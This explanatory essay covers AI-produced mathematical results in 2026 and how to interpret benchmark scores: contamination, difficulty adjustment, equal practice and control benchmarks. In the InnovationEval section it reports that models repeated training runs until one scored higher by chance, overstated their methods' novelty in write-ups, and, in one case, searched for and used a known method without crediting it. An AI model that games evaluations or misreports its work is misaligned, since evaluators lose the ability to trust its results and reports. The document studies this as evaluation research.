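djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026, working with internal Claude models.

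The largest batch of results came from OpenAI on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 5.9% of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI also published a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

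Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, which might require more searching than insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These results differ from those earlier in the year, when one could suspect that models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted in August that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples.

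Recalled answers can't explain results on this scale. Recalled methods might explain many of them.

### Known ideas in new places

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), written in May, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that models' clever arguments often turned out to have precedents, so one could still believe that models were only combining existing knowledge. He added that quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics does the same.

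Rafi and Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, made a stronger version of the argument in August. They divided AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They counted the distance problem among the new applications because the model's counterexample used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. They argued that an expert in that field would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. In their view, AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

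The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) supports this picture for at least two of the October results. His favourite trick replaces a geometric shape with a related object from another field. He found that trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in print, but Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative".

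Gowers's own experiment shows in more detail how an idea can be new even though its parts are old. Take a set of k whole numbers and add them h at a time, allowing repeats. How many different totals there are depends on how often two sums coincide. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had asked how large the numbers must be if sets of this kind are to produce every possible count of totals. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a construction that used, among other things, powers of a number such as 4. When 0 is also in the set, the powers of 4 produce a few coincidences of the form

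4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ = 4ᵃ⁺¹ + 0 + 0 + 0.

These coincidences are useful, but powers grow exponentially, so the numbers become enormous. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro replaced the chain 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on with separate pairs, u and 4u. It took the values of u from a set whose short sums never coincide except when they contain the same numbers. Each pair still gives

u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0,

but the pairs don't form a chain, so the numbers can be much smaller. For a fixed h, they now grow only as a power of k.

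Rajagopal said that the idea was "completely original" as far as he could tell, and that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The model took less than an hour and had no mathematical help from Gowers. However, methods for constructing such values of u date from 1938 and 1963, and the rest of the proof closely follows Rajagopal's own. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis.

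### Results that are harder to call recombination

OpenAI's October results include a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a wide strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a very small part of that strip. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so even a major advance like this one can come from combining known ones.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for a new idea. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the two codes she named for comparison. A new mathematical object like this is closer to what Rafi and Schneier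 had not yet seen. However, Moshkovitz wrote this on the night of the release, before anyone had fully understood the proof.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The proofs show that no formula or procedure using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent. Such a proof has to rule out every possible procedure, so it is not a counterexample. It is also hard to argue that nobody with the right expertise had looked, because specialists had worked on the problem since the late 1970s. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the recombination view, though specialists will have to study the proofs to say whether the central idea is new.

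A computer can check that a proof is correct long before anyone can say where its ideas came from. In the post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari looks forward to learning more about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians come to understand it.

### What would separate recombination from a new idea

The claim that AI only recombines known ideas can't be tested until someone specifies how large the recombined pieces are. Every proof is a recombination if the pieces are small enough. In Lean, for example, even the most original proof consists of a few kinds of logical step in a particular order. But if the pieces are whole theories, almost any proof contains something new. A reasonable choice of piece is a technique or lemma that a specialist would recognize and could cite.

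The most direct test is to look for an earlier text that supplies the key step, as Sauer did when he recognized his own trick. Finding one shows that the step was familiar, but a failed search could just mean that nobody looked in the right place. OpenAI's write-ups of its proofs make the search harder. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised* that the citations can be incomplete, and they have set up a website where mathematicians can improve the write-ups. Moshkovitz complained that citations in the Unique Games proof were often irrelevant.

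An evaluator could also give a list of the proof's known ingredients to a weaker model that couldn't solve the problem. If it then found the proof, the hard part was choosing the ingredients. If it still failed, the proof might contain a further idea, or the model might be unable to carry out such a long argument. To tell these apart, the evaluator could give the same model the ingredients of an equally long proof that specialists agree contains no new idea.

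Choosing which ideas to combine can itself be a considerable achievement. Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. According to Castelvecchi, people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability. The model worked with the original wording, though its solution still made an implicit link to probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". If that is right, the solution may have been unfamiliar because everyone had learned to start differently. Combination tests can't easily reproduce this, because the evaluator usually chooses in advance which skills to combine.

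The usefulness of an idea doesn't show whether it was a recombination, because an old tool that works in a new field can be as fruitful as a new tool. So the distance counterexample could still be a recombination, even though mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture by Erdős. The cleanest experiment would be one like Hassabis's relativity test, in which a model has to invent a concept missing from its training data (hyperpolation, in Ord's terms). Running such an experiment on a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

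### Whether a model can judge novelty

*Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* gives evaluators with hundreds of proofs to examine a reason not to rely on another model to judge whether the ideas are new. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested six models, from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, on ideas from machine-learning research.

The researchers used peer reviews from a 2026 conference to decide which ideas were novel. They chose 154 ideas from highly rated papers that reviewers praised as original and 145 from rejected papers whose originality reviewers questioned. In a second test, they paired each of the 154 ideas with one that a language model generated from a simple prompt, and assumed that the human idea was more novel. An expert who checked 30 of these pairs, most of them chosen because the best judge had got them wrong, preferred the human idea every time.

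In one experiment, changing a few words in the prompt shifted a model's accuracy at picking the more novel idea by more than 50 percentage points. Letting models search the literature or reason for longer did not consistently help. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt.

If two reasonable prompts lead a model to opposite verdicts on the same pair of ideas, at least one verdict is wrong, even if reviewers are unreliable judges of novelty. More serious limitations are that the models are no longer the best available and that short descriptions of machine-learning ideas differ from mathematical proofs.

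A model is more useful for finding a possible precedent than for judging whether a result is new, because a person can read the paper the model finds and check it for the key step. DeepMind's nine forgotten solutions show that models can be good at finding precedents.

### Successes without the failures

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say little about the rest. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI presented ten mathematical results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. An estimate in Understanding AI put the success rate at 1% to 5% at most.

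In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October results, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of attempts. Those statistics made it possible to calculate a success rate, which the table compares with others.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
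| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |

The rates don't measure progress precisely, because the problems differed in difficulty and the models had different amounts of computation. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which problems it covers.

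Unreported failures matter because solved problems aren't a random sample of open ones, though they don't make a proof less correct or its idea less new. As an invented example, suppose that known methods are enough for 400 of 4,000 open problems, and that a model solves 80% of those but only 1% of the rest. It would solve 320 + 36 = 356 problems, close to OpenAI's total, and 90% of its solutions would use only known methods. A model that solved 9% of both kinds would produce about the same total, but only 10% of its solutions would use only known methods. To tell these models apart, specialists would have to classify a random sample of the problems by the methods they need, including problems that the model failed to solve, and they could only guess at the methods needed for a problem that nobody has solved.

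A list that existed before the attempts at least prevents a company from choosing the problems afterwards. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests using established lists such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. djbinder's ranking has a similar advantage as long as the mentions date from before the solutions. But a count of solved problems still pools every attempt by every company, so it measures what the whole field has achieved rather than how likely one model is to solve a given problem.

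### Rediscovering a training method

In machine-learning research, evaluators can test a model on an idea that people have already had but the model hasn't seen, so they have a known solution to compare with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The evaluators compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

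Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed down training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the methods sound newer than they were.

Epoch AI believed that these two models didn't know SDPO because the paper was too recent to be in their training data and they had no internet access during the test. By contrast, models released later, whose training data probably included the paper, showed signs of memorizing its details. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched for the name "SDPO" in the code it was given. It achieved the highest score with a partial version of the method, without crediting it.

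The comparison is unusually clean because the task stayed the same and the evaluators had good evidence about which models knew the idea. But the newer models were also more capable in general, which could explain part of their advantage. As a better control, the evaluators gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which supplied the idea without changing the model. Fable 5 still didn't match the original result, so the missing idea was not the only obstacle. Fable 5.1, one of the newer models, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several unsuccessful experiments.

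InnovationEval also covers only one method, so it can't show how often models would succeed with others. If each model had an independent 9.3% chance of matching a given method, the same as the share of problems on which OpenAI published results in October, there would be an 82% chance that both would fail. The contrast with mathematics is therefore less sharp than it looks. Machine-learning research might also be harder for models for reasons other than novelty. Testing a training method takes hours of computation and gives noisy results, while a mathematical argument can be checked without an experiment.

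Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment on a narrower task. The company gave 18 models a small language model to train and asked them to reach a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible, mostly by improving the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Over 153 runs without internet access, the best result came from Fable 5, which cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record was 2,600, so Fable 5 closed

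(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, which resembled published ones, and the best models stood out by testing them more carefully.

Fable 5 came close to the human record on one task and achieved almost nothing on the other. This is consistent with models doing much better when known ideas are enough, but the tasks differ in too many ways to prove it. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, which favours high scores. It also did not establish which of the winning ideas were in each model's training data. An evaluator could find out more by dating each improvement in the human record and checking whether a model also finds those published after its knowledge cutoff.

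## Working from a benchmark score to a claim about ability

People who use a language model usually have a benchmark score and want to know how well the model would do on their own tasks. How well the score predicts this depends on how hard the benchmark's items were, how many had equivalents in the training data, and whether the new tasks are similar in both respects.

### Adjusting a score for duplicates and difficulty

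In a hypothetical example, a model scores 85% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and a search of its training data finds semantic duplicates of 700 of them. The model gets 94% of those 700 right and 64% of the other 300. These results alone don't establish that having a duplicate in the training data raises accuracy by 30 points, or that the model's real ability is 64%.

Easy items may be more likely to have duplicates, perhaps because more people write about them. Spiesberger and colleagues found this pattern among the CodeForces problems. Splitting the items by difficulty changes the result.

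| Items | With duplicates | Without duplicates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (660) | 97% of 600 | 95% of 60 | 2 points |
| Hard (340) | 76% of 100 | 56.25% of 240 | 19.75 points |
| All, unadjusted | 94% of 700 | 64% of 300 | 30 points |
| All, weighted by difficulty | 89.9% | 81.8% | 8 points |

Of the items with duplicates, 86% are easy, compared with 20% of those without. The 30-point gap therefore mostly compares easy items with hard ones. To correct for this, the evaluator weights the accuracies on easy and hard items by their shares of the whole benchmark, 66% and 34%. For items without duplicates, this gives

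0.66 · 95% + 0.34 · 56.25% = 81.8%.

The same calculation for items with duplicates gives 89.9%, so the gap shrinks to 8 points. The actual score of 85% lies between the two figures because only some of the items have duplicates. On this estimate, the duplicates raised the score by about 3 points.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the hard items. Someone who cares only about hard problems without duplicates should expect a score of about 56%, not 82%.

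The estimate of 82% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 86% and includes the original score. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 60 easy items without duplicates. Writing a few hundred more of these items would make the estimate much more precise.

The calculation also assumes that items with and without duplicates are equally hard within each level of difficulty. If the hard items with duplicates are easier than the hard items without them, part of the 20-point gap comes from that difference and not from the duplicates. Using more levels reduces this problem but leaves fewer items in each.

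The difficulty ratings must not come from the results of models with similar training, because adjusting for such ratings would remove part of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure.

The search must also find most of the duplicates. If it missed duplicates of a fifth of the 240 hard items, and the model got 76% of those items right, the model's accuracy on the rest would be 51%, not 56%. A developer's statement that it filtered its data does not replace a search. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' filters, none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs the researchers had found.

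Finally, training on duplicates may also have helped the model with the other items, as it did in the murder-mystery experiment, but the table can't show by how much. The 82% is therefore an estimate of how this model would do on similar items without duplicates, not of how it would have done if the duplicates had never been in its training data.

The answer changes if the intended use has a different mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks are hard and none has a duplicate, the expected accuracy is

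0.2 · 95% + 0.8 · 56.25% = 64%.

This matches the unadjusted figure because 80% of the 300 items without duplicates are hard. If only 10% of the tasks are hard, the expected accuracy is 91%. If the tasks match the benchmark in both difficulty and the share with duplicates, the best estimate is the original 85%.

Outsiders can't fill in the table for a closed model. They could search an open corpus to see which items have publicly available equivalents, but the developer may have added more equivalents through synthetic data or practice tasks.

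### Giving every model the same practice

Models can differ in how much training they have had on a test's format, even if none was trained on a duplicate of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data. They don't consider it cheating, and compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers let everyone do. To correct for it, they fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing scores.

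They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, meaning models without later training as assistants. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

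That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The models' rankings on GSM8K also changed by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved 21 places.

The newer models' lead depended on the format of the test. ARC, a school science test, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, normally score a model by which answer it considers the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each answer, the newer models lost their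 lead there. This is strong evidence that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't know more than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models' original lead was partly a real difference in skill, which the fine-tuning removed by teaching the skill to all the models.

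The method requires access to the models' weights, enough task data and a lot of computation. Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The method also assumes that training on the task eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a model that had already been trained on the task would stay ahead, and a developer with better private training data could keep an advantage that outsiders can't match. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes don't apply to current models.

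*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) proposes a way to give models equal practice without a training set. A model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the test questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that match its most common answer to the same question, so this second step doesn't require the correct answers.

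They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, most of that lead disappeared. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead, so the method doesn't erase all differences. The method also gave steadier results than fine-tuning. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems varied by less than 1% with the choice of the first question, but by more than 16% with the choice of fine-tuning data.

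Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity. Another possible explanation is that the extra reinforcement learning taught the base model to reason better, as the earlier fine-tuning had done for the other models. They found that practice on half of the questions helped equally with the other half, which rules out memorization of particular questions but not a gain confined to this kind of question.

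Giving models equal practice is therefore a good way to compare them if someone will later fine-tune them for a known task, but not a good way to find out how they handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Choosing a control benchmark

To show whether a gain carries over, a control benchmark must differ from the main one in more than name and source. Otherwise, the same trick can raise scores on both.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* how badly a plausible choice can fail. They studied small models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage. These models sometimes take shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell on questions where a shortcut didn't work. They then ranked the models by this measure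 of reliance on shortcuts and compared the ranking with rankings by accuracy on six test sets. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Test set | Correlation with resistance to shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own test portion | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Researchers had used all five other datasets as out-of-distribution tests for SQuAD models, yet two of them were much worse at ranking the models than SQuAD's own test portion. One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best test. With so few models, the differences among the top four datasets could be due to chance, and the models were much weaker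 than current ones. When choosing a control, it helps to look for known shortcuts and check whether they work on both tests.

The control must also be able to show a gain, so the model's starting score must be well above chance and leave room for improvement. It also needs enough items to detect that gain reliably. Suppose a model scores 55% on a control with 200 items. If the runs before and after training are independent, the standard error of the change is about 5 points. If the score on the main benchmark rose by 10 points and half of that gain carried over to the control, the evaluator would find a significant gain on the control only 17% of the time.

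One way to check the control is to run it on two models that clearly differ in the ability, such as a small and a large version of the same model. If their scores are about the same, the control is too insensitive to show that a gain failed to carry over.

Choosing a control because its scores correlate with the main benchmark's across many models is less helpful. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different fields, and offers two explanations. Models may have a general ability that affects all their scores, or companies may work on each field separately and release models only when they have improved in many. In the second case, two scores can rise together without any skill carrying over from one test to the other.

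### Whether covering every useful task would be enough

One could object that telling familiar problems from novel ones is unnecessary if developers can bring every useful task into the training distribution. A model trained on every task people want it to do would be useful even if it generalized poorly to anything else. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a fundamental objection to their own project and accept that it is valid.

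Developers already do some of this by buying practice tasks and imitating benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pretraining documents by how close they are to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest example, so the method mostly collects related material rather than copies. Training on that material can raise scores even if no benchmark examples have leaked.

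The problem with the objection is that there are many kinds of rare task. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the kth most common kind is 1/k times as frequent as the most common one. The 10,000 most common kinds would then make up 68% of all use, and the 100,000 most common would make up 84%. Covering the last 16% would mean adding the other 900,000 kinds.

Cost makes this a practical limit. Barber and Denain reported a range of prices for practice tasks that includes $1,000 per task. At that price, with 100 practice tasks for each kind, covering 10,000 kinds would cost $1 billion and covering a million would cost $100 billion. The real cost would probably be lower, because models can generate practice tasks more cheaply and practice on one kind of task helps with similar kinds. But help with similar kinds is itself generalization, so the case for coverage still relies on some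 of the generalization that coverage was meant to replace.

Tasks also change. If 2% of the tasks in a field change every month and a model's training data are six months old, about 11% of the tasks will differ from those the model practised. Nobody can provide practice for a task they haven't foreseen. In InnovationEval, for example, two models failed to match a training method that was too new to be in their data.

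Other tasks are hard to train models on because nobody can write a reliable automatic grader for them. Choosing a research direction is an example, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI considers it unclear how well reinforcement learning generalizes to such tasks, but thinks it entirely possible that models lose little ability on them.

Spiesberger and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing, first, that anyone who relies on coverage should say so, because relying on it departs from the usual assumption that test items are separate from the training data. This seems right, since disclosure takes little effort and helps readers understand what a score means. They also argue that even perfect interpolation may not be equivalent in practice to generalizing beyond the training distribution. They cite Balestriero and colleagues' work on convex hulls, but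 it gives this second argument little support, because hull membership is a poor guide to whether a network succeeds.

For common, stable tasks with checkable results, coverage is probably enough, and how the model acquired the skill makes little practical difference. The argument is much weaker for rare, changing or unforeseen tasks. Its strength there depends on how quickly accuracy falls as tasks become less familiar, which no one has measured for the best current models across a wide range of work.

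### Evidence from real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In a later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

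This is good evidence that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee satisfactory work, at least at one research organization, but it is weaker evidence about familiarity. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, but they also give other reasons for the difference between scores and work. Many benchmarks measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, and many contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Real work also requires gathering context and using tools. A model could fall short for any of these reasons even if it had practised similar tasks.

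METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from November 2026 on abilities relevant to AI research and conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

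*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

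These results fit the view that models improve most where automatic graders make practice easy. But models might struggle with judgment for other reasons, and "useful to METR's staff" is a high standard. It would help to know how often evaluations designed by human newcomers meet that standard.

Time horizons have become hard to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if time horizons double every four months. The interval was so wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks and the suite had few very long ones. For many of the long tasks, METR had only estimated how long people would take. The new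 suite contains longer tasks, which should help, but estimating human times for them is still difficult.

Even an accurate time horizon does not measure difficulty for models on a uniform scale. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to analyse 26 models' results on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fitted difficulty includes familiarity, so one possible explanation is that the 30-minute tasks were more familiar to models than the shorter ones. Testing this would require measuring familiarity separately.

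### Which decisions depend on the answer

Someone buying a tool for routine work usually doesn't need to know whether a model recalls or reasons. If a company wants to read invoices that will look the same next year as they do now, a model trained on millions of similar ones is ideal. The best evidence is the model's accuracy on a random sample of the company's past invoices. If it reads 80% of 200 invoices correctly, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, which is often precise enough for a decision. The buyer should keep testing the model, because the result may no longer hold if the invoices change.

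A buyer who has to rely on public scores should use the ones closest to the work the model will do. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

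Forecasts depend heavily on why scores rise. If scores rise because developers train models on more kinds of task, progress in a neglected field may be slow until someone pays for training there. If they rise because of a general ability, models should improve in that field even without targeted training.

Familiarity can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models' MMLU scores stayed near chance until pretraining used about 10²² arithmetic operations. When the models were first trained on 64,000 task examples, scores began to rise at about 6 · 10²⁰ operations, a seventeenth as many. The smaller models had scored poorly mostly because they couldn't show their knowledge in that format. A forecaster who saw only the original scores would have expected the ability to require far more pretraining than it did.

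In safety assessment, whether a problem was new to the model matters more for some conclusions than for others. A model that can break into a computer network is dangerous whether it worked out the attack or had seen a similar one. The distinction still affects how widely the danger extends, because a model that knows only one kind of attack threatens fewer systems.

A failure on a dangerous task is harder to interpret, because the model might succeed after a little practice. In Wang and Heckel's work on medical diagnosis, models that scored poorly at first became about as accurate as doctors after practising the test's format. An evaluator should therefore give a model practice, worked examples and suitable tools before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability.

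The distinction between familiar and novel problems matters most for claims that a model behaves safely. Developers train models on examples of good behaviour, and a safety test may resemble those examples. If it does, passing the test shows that the model behaves well in familiar situations, but the most worrying situations may be ones that nobody thought to include.

### What a report should state

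Readers can judge what a score means for their purpose if the report states:

- which definition of "in-distribution" the evaluator used, and in what respect any "novel" items are new;
- how the evaluator measured difficulty, and whether models' results influenced the ratings;
- which stages of the training data someone searched, by what method, and roughly what share of duplicates the search would miss;
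- accuracy at each level of difficulty, with and without duplicates, including the number of items and the standard error;
- the score on a control benchmark, with evidence that the control can register a gain;
- what the developer has disclosed about practice on similar tasks, and any practice the evaluator added;
- the tools, memory, length limits and number of attempts the model had;
- how many problems the model tried, including those it failed;
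- the intended use, and how its tasks differ from the benchmark's in difficulty and familiarity.
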